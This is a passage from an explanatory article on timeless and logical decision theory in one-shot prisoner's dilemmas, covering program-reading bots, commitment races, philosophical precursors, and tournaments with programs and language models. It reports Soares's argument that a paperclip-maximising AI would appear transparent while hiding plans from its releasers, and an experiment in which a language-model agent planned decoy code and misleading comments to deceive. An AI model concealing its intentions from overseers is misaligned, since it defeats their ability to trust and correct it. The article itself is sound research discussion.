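| Exact copy | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |
| FairBot | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |
| DefectBot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Defect |
| CooperateBot | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Defect |
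| CDT agent choosing a move | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Defect |
| Agent committed to defecting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Defect |

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, but PrudentBot defects against it, and so does a TDT agent. In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares says the agent should defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it if the rock is the only opponent there is.

He allows an exception. Suppose that a tenth of all opponents are such rocks, and that the rest cooperate only with agents that cooperate both with them and with rocks. With the standard payoffs, an agent that cooperates with every opponent gets 2 in each game. An agent that defects against rocks gets 3 from them and 1 from the rest, or 1.2 on average. Cooperating with rocks is better as long as they make up less than half of the opponents. But an agent that already knows it faces a rock, and will never play again, gains nothing from how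 others would have treated it. It would cooperate with the rock only if it were updateless, choosing its policy as if it had not yet learned which opponent it had.

The CDT agent defects even if it has read the TDT agent's code and understands it perfectly, because defection still dominates. It can do better by replacing itself with FairBot before the TDT agent reads it. It has a causal reason to do so, because the TDT agent will then cooperate with the replacement and both will get 2.

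An agent that has irrevocably committed itself to defecting is equivalent to DefectBot. If the TDT agent can see the commitment, it defects, so the committed agent gets 1 instead of the 2 it could have had. Openly committing to defect is therefore pointless in a prisoner's dilemma against a TDT agent. It can help if the opponent cannot tell who has made the commitment, or in a different game, where the best reply to aggression is to give way.

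### What mutual cooperation requires

Under the standard payoffs, a TDT agent cooperates only if it believes that s − f is above one half. Mutual cooperation also requires that the opponent actually cooperate when the agent's computation returns "cooperate". If the opponent is another TDT agent, it must hold the corresponding belief about the first agent.

FairBot satisfies these conditions without following any decision theory, so the players do not both have to follow TDT. Following TDT also does not guarantee cooperation, because two TDT agents that reason differently and cannot read each other will defect if each thinks the other's output is mostly independent of its own.

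TDT also has trouble when each player's decision depends on the other's. In 2009 Yudkowsky said that the theory worked only where the other player's decision depends only on the agent's own choice. Newcomb's problem meets this condition by stipulation, and the game with a copy meets it by symmetry. But an opponent might cooperate only if the agent's cooperation depends on the opponent's. Each decision then depends on how the other depends on it, and Yudkowsky did not know how to resolve such cases in general. A programmer can write a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will match its move, and two such programs can cooperate under suitable conditions. This handles the problem for one kind of program but does not provide a general rule for making decisions.

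Reading the opponent too thoroughly can also destroy the dependence. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, described two similar agents, one of which has enough computing power to simulate the other to the end. Once the faster agent knows the slower one's move, its own output seems to make no difference to that move, so it defects. The slower agent foresees this and defects as well.

Another commenter objected that the faster agent could prove general facts about the slower one without running it, and asked why the faster agent would provoke mutual defection. Dai replied that in his formulation the agent did not choose how to do its mathematics. Under his theory, agents were not to revise their policy based on what they observed, but there was no corresponding rule for what they calculated. He added the case to his list of unsolved problems.

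### Hiding among cooperators

Yudkowsky's 2010 paper claims that CDT and EDT agents that can rewrite themselves will choose to imitate a TDT agent "on a large class of problems". In August 2009, soon after Yudkowsky sketched the theory on LessWrong, Dai had asked him about a case that seemed to create the opposite incentive.

An organiser has built two AIs that run TDT and cannot alter themselves. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples, so neither cares about the other's goal. You design a third AI, and the organiser shows its source code to the other two. The organiser then picks two of the three at random to play one prisoner's dilemma, without telling them whom they are facing. If both cooperate, each gets 5. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0.

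If you submit a CDT agent, each TDT agent that is picked has an even chance of facing the other TDT agent or yours. Cooperating has an expected payoff of half of 5, or 2.5, and defecting has a payoff of 1, so the TDT agents cooperate. Your agent defects and gets 6. If you submit a TDT agent instead, everyone cooperates and it gets 5. You therefore do better by submitting the CDT agent, whichever theory you follow yourself. With the standard payoffs, the TDT agents would be indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

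Dai then considered a case without a designer, in which the agent plays the game itself and can rewrite its own code beforehand. There, a TDT agent would apparently gain by turning itself into a CDT agent.

Yudkowsky answered that a TDT agent should never rewrite itself as a CDT agent. Anything that made it want to do so should make it simply defect instead, because the theory is supposed to give the same answer at different times. He admitted that he would be in trouble if someone could construct a counterexample in which the other players responded only to an agent's decisions, not to the algorithm behind them. Dai replied that rewriting makes the agent indistinguishable from players who had been CDT agents from the start, so the others cannot single it out. Another commenter pointed out that the others could still infer that a player who looked like a CDT agent had probably planned to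 look like one.

Yudkowsky also suggested that the two TDT agents might adopt a policy of defecting whenever someone submitted a CDT agent, to give designers an incentive to submit TDT agents. Defecting would lower each TDT agent's payoff by 1.5 per game, so the policy makes sense only if designers take it into account. The designer would like the two agents to treat the submission as settled and make the best of it, and they would like the designer to do the same with their policy. Yudkowsky called who acts first in such negotiations an open problem.

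Another commenter replied with a case in which nobody responds to incentives. In a population of TDT agents, a child named Bob is born with a random mutation that makes him use CDT. He plays many games with neighbours who cannot tell him from a TDT agent. Let m be the share of the population with Bob's mutation. With the standard payoffs, a TDT agent that cooperates expects 2(1 − m), and Bob expects 3(1 − m) + m = 3 − 2m, which is always 1 more. The TDT agents have reason to keep cooperating until m reaches one half. If higher payoffs meant more children, the mutation would spread at least that far.

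Yudkowsky compared such an opponent to a piece of cardboard marked "D". A population of TDT agents may keep cooperating if cardboard is rare enough. The cardboard will then do better than the agents, but this does not make it more rational. If a designer submits the cardboard because she expects the TDT agents to cooperate anyway, her choice depends on their policy, so treating her choice as coming first is questionable. He conceded that a small group could profit from defecting if it were indistinguishable from a large group of cooperators and its decision really came first. He thought the main gap in his theory was that it did not say which decisions come first in this sense.

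Yudkowsky (2016) returned to the problem in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, where he imagines a player who meets 98 agents following logical decision theory (LDT), his umbrella term for TDT and its relatives. The 98 agents cannot read anyone's code, and they cooperate to avoid defecting against one another. With the standard payoffs, a CDT player gets 98 × 3 = 294, while an LDT player gets 98 × 2 = 196.

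He replies that the advantage does not come from CDT. A slightly altered LDT agent whose choice was no longer correlated with the others' could also defect against them, and would still do better than a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem. He also argues that the contest is unfair. He imagines a $20 note in the street and a Predictor who bombed an orphanage two days ago if the LDT algorithm's output was to pick up the note. An LDT agent leaves the note and a CDT agent takes it. The CDT agent thinks they had the same opportunity, but on the LDT view the orphanage depended only on the LDT agent's choice. Similarly, in the tournament, 98 players mirror the LDT agent's choice and none mirror the CDT agent's.

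Yudkowsky nevertheless concedes that the orphanage example is technically enough to refute the claim that LDT agents do well in every problem that is fair by CDT's standards, and in others too. He also grants that the tournament seems a fairly natural situation. Dai's objection therefore refutes the claim that following TDT always does at least as well as following CDT. It does not show that CDT is a good general policy, because the defector gains only while most of the others cooperate.

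### Chicken and the order of commitment

Dai suggested that the order of decisions might depend on who can simulate whom. If Ann can simulate Bob but he cannot simulate her, then Ann has to take Bob's decision as given, while Bob can treat hers as a response to his. Bob's decision then comes first in this order, even if Ann makes hers earlier in time.

The game of Chicken shows why this matters. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Swapping the two lowest of the standard payoffs turns the prisoner's dilemma into Chicken:

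| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Row goes straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Column throws the steering wheel out of the window, Row's best reply is to swerve, and Column gets 3. Under Dai's proposal, the driver with less computing power would get this advantage, so a driver would benefit from being slow. Yudkowsky thought that more computing power should never harm a rational agent, and that if both drivers wanted to decide first, probably neither would succeed. Others noted that deciding second is better in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, and Dai agreed.

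The prisoner's dilemma is easier than Chicken because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and neither can force the other into a worse deal by openly committing to defect. But unequal bargains are still possible. In Oesterheld's example, Row always cooperates for a payoff of 1.2, and Column cooperates 60% of the time for 2.4. Suppose that Column demands this bargain and commits to defecting if Row refuses, which would leave Row with 1. Row should accept if Column would have made the demand whatever Row's policy was. But if Column made it only because Row's code showed that Row would accept, Row would have done better with a policy of refusing. TDT's test gives different answers depending on which player's policy came first, and the theory does not determine which did.

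A popular response is to insist on a fair division and refuse demands more often the more unfair they are. For example, Row could accept Column's demand only 70% of the time. Column would then expect 1 + 0.7 × 1.4 = 1.98, slightly less than the 2 it could get from equal cooperation, so it would have no reason to make the demand. Row would expect 1.14 if Column made the demand anyway.

DiGiovanni objects that this works only if the other side adjusts its demand to the policy or adopts a compatible one. An agent that refuses to adjust its demands to those of others cannot be confident that they will adjust to its demands. Following the same decision theory would not guarantee that they do, because two agents can still differ in their evidence, prior beliefs and how they model the problem.

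DiGiovanni also discusses a proposal by Yudkowsky for agents that disagree about what is fair. Each agent lists fallback offers, beginning with the division it considers fair. If that division gives each agent 100, its next offers might be 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. The agents move down their lists until they can agree. Each fallback gives both agents less than the offer before it, so neither gains by starting from a self-serving idea of fairness. But an agent that expects its opponent to back down anyway may refuse to take part, because the procedure would make conflict less harmful and so might encourage the opponent to demand more.

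### Commitment races

If committing first is an advantage, agents have a reason to commit before they have thought carefully. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes agents that choose only by expected consequences as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten others when they expect it to work and give in to credible threats. An agent gives way to the commitments it knows about when it decides, so each agent wants others to learn of its commitments before they make their own. "First" again refers to this order of learning, not to clock time.

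In Kokotajlo's example of how this could go wrong, two AIs each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying differently. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose the first side can get any amount x from 5 to 10, leaving the second side 20 − 2x, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. The Nash solution gives them 5 and 10, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about 6.7 each. If each side insists on the solution that favours it, their demands are incompatible, even though both solutions are respectable standards of fairness. Kokotajlo claims that the stakes justify working to prevent such disasters, but not that they are the default.

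Some people hope that updateless agents will avoid the race, because such agents can always do what a wiser earlier self would have committed to. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent thoughtless commitments. But two agents that both disregard what they learn about each other's demands are still playing a simultaneous game of Chicken. With the payoffs above, going straight is better for an agent that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to swerve, so the agents crash if both think this.

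The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, takes a similarly mixed view of conditional commitments in its 2026 research agenda. Such commitments could make cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma, but they could also let several parties lock in incompatible demands.

### Cooperation without generosity

Soares argued in his 2022 essay that TDT's verdict on copies does not imply, as some people infer, that agents following such theories will be kind to one another or to us. In one of his examples, a being called Omicron puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another without predicting anything, and offers both to an LDT agent, which takes both. The agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem only because the Predictor's action depends on its choice, and it cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma only when doing so gets it more of what it wants.

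The essay is mainly about the hope that an AI that wants only paperclips would share the universe with the people who released it. Suppose they inspect its code, find it hard to understand, and release it because they think there is a 50% chance it will keep the bargain. They would also have released it if it were going to betray them, so s and f are equal and the AI gets more by keeping everything. The bargain works only if their decision depends on what this particular AI would later do. The AI has a reason to make itself readable, but a stronger reason to appear readable while hiding its plans. Soares adds that people who could read an AI well enough to make the bargain could probably build a trustworthy AI instead.

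He also thinks that LDT agents would ignore threats, just as FDT recommends refusing blackmail. He calls this a strong guess, and it depends on which other agents the LDT agents expect to meet. If someone would make a threat whatever the agent's policy, and will carry it out unless the agent gives in, then giving in may be better. TDT's advice about threats therefore depends on the same unanswered question as its advice about unequal bargains.

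### Dispositions, resolutions and commitments

Philosophers tried to justify cooperation in a single game long before TDT. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always makes its best move given what the others do. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people it expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. Gauthier assumed that people can partly see one another's dispositions, and argued that it is then rational to become a constrained maximiser.

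How reliably people must recognise each other's dispositions for constrained maximisers to do better depends on the payoffs. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, g the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and h the probability that a straightforward maximiser deceives one of them. With the standard payoffs, a constrained maximiser expects 1 + rg − (1 − r)h and a straightforward maximiser expects 1 + 2rh. Constrained maximisers do better if g/h is above 1 + 1/r. If they make up half the population, recognition must be more than three times as likely as deception. Even if they make up nearly all of it, recognition must be about twice as likely.

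This explains why someone would want to be disposed to cooperate, but not why she should cooperate when she has to choose. Gauthier held that if a disposition is rational, so are the choices that express it. Derek Parfit had already argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that this does not follow, because it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In 1994, Gauthier narrowed his view, holding that a plan is worth carrying out only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if she had never adopted it. By this standard she should keep a promise to cooperate, since she gets 2 instead of 1, but she need not carry out a threat that has failed.

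Edward McClennen argued that a rational agent can be "resolute", meaning she follows a plan because she adopted it, even if another act now looks better. Yudkowsky discusses a game McClennen published in 1985. Row moves first and chooses D or not-D. Column sees Row's move and then chooses U or not-U.

| | Column chooses not-U | Column chooses U |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses not-D** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
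| **Row chooses D** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column always gains by choosing U. Row foresees this and chooses D, so both get 2. If Column could firmly resolve to choose not-U, and Row knew it, Row would choose not-D and they would get 4 and 3. A resolute Column keeps the resolution after Row has moved, even though nothing enforces it. An updateless agent would do the same.

A recent proposal recasts FDT and its relatives entirely in terms of commitment. Everyone agrees that it can be useful to commit in advance, for instance to refusing a blackmailer who can predict whether one will pay. An agent could therefore make a single general commitment to act, from now on, in whatever way it would have been best to have committed to. An agent who kept this commitment would do nearly everything that FDT recommends, but the proposal does not claim that the past depends on present choices or that each resulting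 act is rational in itself.

The proposal is meant to make even MacAskill's hardest case against FDT easier to understand. You see a bomb in the left box, and taking the right box costs $100. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases would have put the bomb there only if it expected you to take the right box. FDT recommends taking the left box and burning to death. On the commitment reading, it made sense beforehand to accept a tiny risk of death to avoid an almost certain loss of $100, and you were extraordinarily unlucky. Someone can accept this and still think it would be madness to keep the commitment. The proposal's author doubts that it can avoid the metaphysical questions in the end. For cases where an opponent is only similar to you, the proposal also still needs an explanation of what would be different if you had committed otherwise.

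A CDT agent can make many of these commitments for causal reasons. If it can rewrite itself today, it has reason to become an agent that cooperates with FairBot and with anyone else who reads its code from now on. But suppose somebody copied it yesterday and sent the copy away, and neither will ever read the other's new code. Rewriting itself today cannot affect what the copy does, so CDT gives it no reason to cooperate, and the two will defect against each other. Two TDT agents in that position cooperate without any earlier commitment. TDT therefore adds most to CDT when the opponent's move depends on the agent's reasoning but the agent never had a chance to influence that move by making a commitment.

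## Trials with submitted programs and language models

Since 2013, people and language models have taken part in several trials in which each side could read the other's program or written strategy. In nearly all of them, a player's submission could influence the opponent, so the trials are mostly about program games and only indirectly about TDT.

### The 2013 tournament

In 2013 a LessWrong user organised a tournament of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas between programs that received each other's source code. The 21 entries were all written in the programming language Scheme. Each program played once against each of the others and had ten seconds to return a move. If a program crashed or ran out of time, it was scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent was scored as if the program had defected. The prize for the highest total score was half a bitcoin.

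The three highest scorers ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. Glass cites this result in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) as a sign of how badly attempts to analyse the code had failed. But a single run of a tournament with so many random moves is a poor guide to which programs were good. One participant later ran the whole tournament another hundred times, and the order changed:

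| Entrant | What the program did | Score in the tournament | Average over 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Random, usually defecting | 39 | 35.0 |
| rpglover64 | Random, even odds | 38 | 32.0 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Random, even odds | 36 | 32.5 |
| selbram | Simulated the opponent, with an extra test | 34 | 36.2 |
| BloodyShrimp | Simulated the opponent | 34 | 34.4 |
| Quinn | Defected against all but the unconditional cooperators | 33 | 37.1 |

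Sy's program apparently defected with probability 80%, but in the original run it defected in 19 of its 20 games. It would defect that often or more in only about 7% of runs. Three entrants submitted programs that always cooperated, yet these scored 24, 26 and 28.

The reruns show that ignoring the code was not the best approach, but they are no more encouraging about cooperation. Quinn's program cooperated only with the three unconditional cooperators, which was meant to fool opponents that used such a program as a test. Against every other program, it waited nine seconds and then defected. An opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time and get 0 instead of the 1 for mutual defection.

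Selbram's program was intended to be more cooperative. Participants had already discussed essentially the same randomised simulator that Oesterheld analysed five years later. Selbram added a test to this design, meant to catch programs that did not seriously examine their opponents, and expected many similar entries and much mutual cooperation. But in the original run, the program defected against all twenty opponents.

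Entrants who tried to read code ran into several problems. Four of the 21 programs played at random, and simulating such a program once reveals little about what it will do next. A program similar to PrudentBot crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran other code, because its author had tested it in an environment that worked differently from the tournament's. Another entrant hastily cut down a program that had similar trouble. Many people were also unfamiliar with Scheme. One entrant had written cleverer programs in Python but did not have time to translate them, and submitted one of the unconditional cooperators instead.

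Entrants could discuss their plans beforehand but could not check what others told them. One entrant announced that his program would cooperate only with programs that cooperated with CooperateBot, then submitted a program that defected only against those programs. The competing programs received his real code, but their authors had only his announcement when writing them.

The rules also made cooperation harder than it is in the theory. Nobody could enter more than one program or copy another entrant's code, which ruled out a group of CliqueBots. Because only first place won the prize, an entrant could benefit from lowering a rival's score without raising their own, as Quinn's nine-second delay did. That delay would be pointless in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The tournament shows that cooperation through source code is fragile when strangers write programs separately and compete for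 rank. It is not evidence against the proof that two FairBots cooperate, and it does not test TDT, because the entrants had made their choices before any program read another.

### Simulation as a tool

A second LessWrong tournament, in 2014, removed some of these difficulties. The organiser gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents, and the game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Two programs that cooperated in every round earned 300 points each. Eleven programs took part, two of them by the same author because of a mix-up. They all played one another, the lower scorers dropped out, and the rest played again until one program won or those left were tied. The organiser ran this contest 1,000 times.

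CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot shared the win in 963 of the contests, after cooperating with one another throughout the final round. TatForTit won 32 contests alone by defecting just before the end of its last match. CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot shared the other five. Four programs, including DefectBot, never got past the first stage.

The successful programs simulated an opponent to find out whether it would punish defection, and cooperated if it would. Simulation also helped with a problem in repeated games of fixed length. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so each player has a reason to defect then. If both will defect in the last round, neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning continues back to the first round.

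CheeseBot's author described a simple program that avoids this. It defects forever once either player has defected. In round 98 it also simulates rounds 99 and 100, and defects immediately if its opponent would defect in either. An opponent that defects in round 98 gains 2 points but then loses 2 in each of the remaining rounds. One that would defect only in round 99 or 100 loses the program's cooperation from round 98 onwards. The opponent therefore does best by cooperating for all 100 rounds. Two copies of the program do this, and their simulations always end because the match has a last round.

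Here the cooperation came mainly from repetition. DavidMonRoBot played plain tit for tat against any opponent that used simulation, and its author thought that tit for tat alone would have done about as well against these programs. SimHatingTitForTat, which used no simulation, had the second-highest average score in the first stage, although it never won a contest. Simulation let programs check what their opponents would do and deterred some late defections. But a causal theorist can explain all of this, because in a repeated game each move affects the opponent's later moves.

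### Language models as programmers

Both tournaments depended on how much time and skill the entrants had. Language models can write and read programs quickly, so researchers can now run many more trials. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by testing whether models can predict a program's behavior from its code. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked the models whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

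The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 88% of the programs after the researchers removed comments and informative class names. When they also replaced variable and function names with meaningless strings, it still got 84% right. Models were worse at predicting programs that used randomness, which had also caused trouble in 2013.

This is a much better record of reading code than that of the 2013 entrants, but the task was easier because every program faced the same unconditional cooperator. To apply TDT's test, an agent must predict what the other program will do for each of the agent's own options. A program that cooperates with CooperateBot might be FairBot or another CooperateBot, and a TDT agent should treat the two differently.

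In their main experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had pairs of agents, all running the model Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. A match had ten stages. At each stage both agents wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds with Hofstadter's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent could see its opponent's program from the previous stage and the results so far. The programs received each other's current code while they played. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive where it helped. Each pairing played ten matches.

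The programs used their opponents' code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat that responded to earlier moves. The agents still kept adapting between stages. Another model, GPT-4o, classified only about 10% of the programs written after the first stage as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

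The programs could in principle check their opponents' actual code, but they mostly stopped doing so. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds, so both the programs and their authors could reward and punish earlier behaviour. The experiment therefore cannot show how much the models would have cooperated by reading code alone. The instructions also mattered, because they told some of the agents to cooperate wherever possible.

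The deceptive agents took some advantage of the cooperative ones but did not do much better than their opponents overall. In a different game, where two players collect coins on a grid, one deceptive agent planned to write a program that looked one move ahead and make it look like a simple greedy rule. It planned to use a decoy function and misleading comments, which could fool only a reader who did not work out what the code does. The finished program had neither, and anyone who read it carefully could see that it looked ahead.

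Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which the more successful types of agent became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. In the coin game, the plain score-maximisers took over from every starting point. Transparent code therefore did not always favour cooperation, even between agents that ran the same underlying model.

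### Programs told to cooperate with similar programs

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to the idea of cooperating with someone similar. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked whether models could write a more tolerant version of CliqueBot. Two agents running DeepSeek-V3, which could not coordinate beforehand, each wrote a program meant to decide by comparing the two programs' code. The programs then played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and the researchers repeated this ten times.

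The programs cooperated in 342 of 400 moves (85.5%), and in 305 of 306 cases after mutual cooperation. That is a high rate for programs written separately, but it is not clear that they cooperated because they were similar. The instructions advised the agents to consider cooperating at the start and suggested tit for tat if the comparison was inconclusive. Two programs that ignored each other's code and played tit for tat would have cooperated every time. A one-shot game, or a comparison with agents that had the same advice but no access to code, would have distinguished these explanations.

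The suggested methods of comparison were also crude. One was to count how often the words for cooperation and defection appeared in the opponent's program. An opponent could imitate such features without changing how it played, so they are weak evidence of the dependence that matters for TDT.

### Strategies in plain language

Glass had players publish their strategies in ordinary prose rather than as programs. His game is a version of the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, decides alone how to divide a sum of money. Here the dictator either shares 60 units equally or takes them all. An amount's value to a player is the natural logarithm of one plus that amount, so extra money matters less to a player who already has some. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires.

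Each strategy meets every other strategy and a copy of itself, acting once as dictator and once as recipient. The two encounters together form a prisoner's dilemma. If both players share, each gets 6.87, and if both take, each gets 4.11. If only one shares, that player gets 3.43 and the other gets 7.55. Sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43. These payoffs are unusually favourable to cooperation, because a TDT agent facing a possible copy should cooperate if the probability that the opponent runs the same computation is above about 20%, compared with 50% under the standard payoffs.

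"Mirror", which shares if and only if the recipient would share with it, scored highest of the nine strategies, with a total of 59.1. An unconditional sharer scored 48.1, and an unconditional taker came last with 40.4. Six of the nine, including both unconditional strategies, were weakly dominated, meaning some other strategy did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. These results depend on the pool, which contained only one unconditional taker.

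The documents were brief, and the models mostly agreed about what they meant. When Glass had two other models judge the same 81 decisions, one matched the published results in 79 cases and the other in 78. No player could publish one strategy and follow another, because the adjudicator applied the published text. An opponent's document therefore predicted its behavior more reliably than it would for people or companies, who can depart from what they write.

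The most revealing case is Mirror against a copy of itself. Both copies follow their rule if both share, and also if both take, so the text does not determine the outcome. Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate, but Mirror does not search for proofs. The adjudicator chose sharing. In a related case, it explained that reciprocal strategies such as tit for tat cooperate when they meet. Glass defends this choice as what the author of such a strategy must have intended, but acknowledges that it comes from the adjudicator, not the strategy. Cooperation in this trial therefore came partly from reading the documents and partly from a habit of interpretation that the model had presumably acquired in training.

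Strategies meant to support cooperation did not always cooperate with each other. "Cooperation coalition" takes from defectors and from anyone who shares with defectors, so it takes from the unconditional sharer. "Chivalry" treats each recipient as that recipient would treat an unconditional sharer. The two therefore take from each other, a mild version of the conflict between Kokotajlo's AIs, which punish each other because they define bullying differently. In simulations with strong selection for success, about 80% of starting populations came to consist mainly of Mirror, the coalition and another conditional cooperator. In the other 20%, Chivalry survived and protected the unconditional sharer.

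Glass concludes that functional decision theory does better than causal decision theory when strategies are open, because a causal decision-maker would take in every encounter, since taking always adds 0.68 to the dictator's payoff. That would be true if she chose separately in each encounter, but players in this game choose a document. A causal decision-maker who expected to meet Mirror would therefore submit a document that shares with it, just as she would submit FairBot if she expected to meet FairBot.

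He also calculates what a group of altruistic authors should submit if they treat their choices as linked, as FDT recommends, and what each should submit if they take the others' choices as given. Both calculations favour conditional cooperation. This supports conditional cooperation as a policy, but we cannot use the game to determine which decision theory is right.

### One-shot play and games against copies

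To separate the theories, a trial would have to prevent players from influencing each other through what they submit. Some experiments with language models are closer to this. According to Glass, *CoopEval*, a 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, found that models with stronger reasoning defect more readily in one-shot games. He suggests that this may be because they lack information about the opponent, since the same sort of reasoning favours conditional cooperation once strategies are public. This is plausible, but his own trial does not establish it, because its models interpreted other people's strategies and had no payoffs of their own.

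If stronger reasoners defected more often, that would not count against TDT, because TDT recommends defecting when a player has no evidence that its opponent's decision depends on its own.

Kundu and colleagues came closer to separating TDT from CDT by telling models how similar their opponents were. CDT gives no reason to cooperate more as the stated similarity rises, so the six models that did so were not consistently following CDT. But EDT would also recommend more cooperation, and ordinary sympathy for one's own kind would have the same effect. The models could not verify the stated similarity, and they may have learned from human writing that cooperating with a copy is the expected answer.

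An experimenter could distinguish TDT from EDT by having an agent play two kinds of opponent that match its move equally often. One would run the same decision procedure as the agent, and the other would match it for an unrelated reason, like the siblings who share a gene. A TDT agent would cooperate only with the first, while an EDT agent would treat both alike if it had no other evidence about them. Even two runs of one language model are not exact twins, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Identical instructions can therefore lead to different moves unless the experimenter removes the randomness or makes it the same in both runs.
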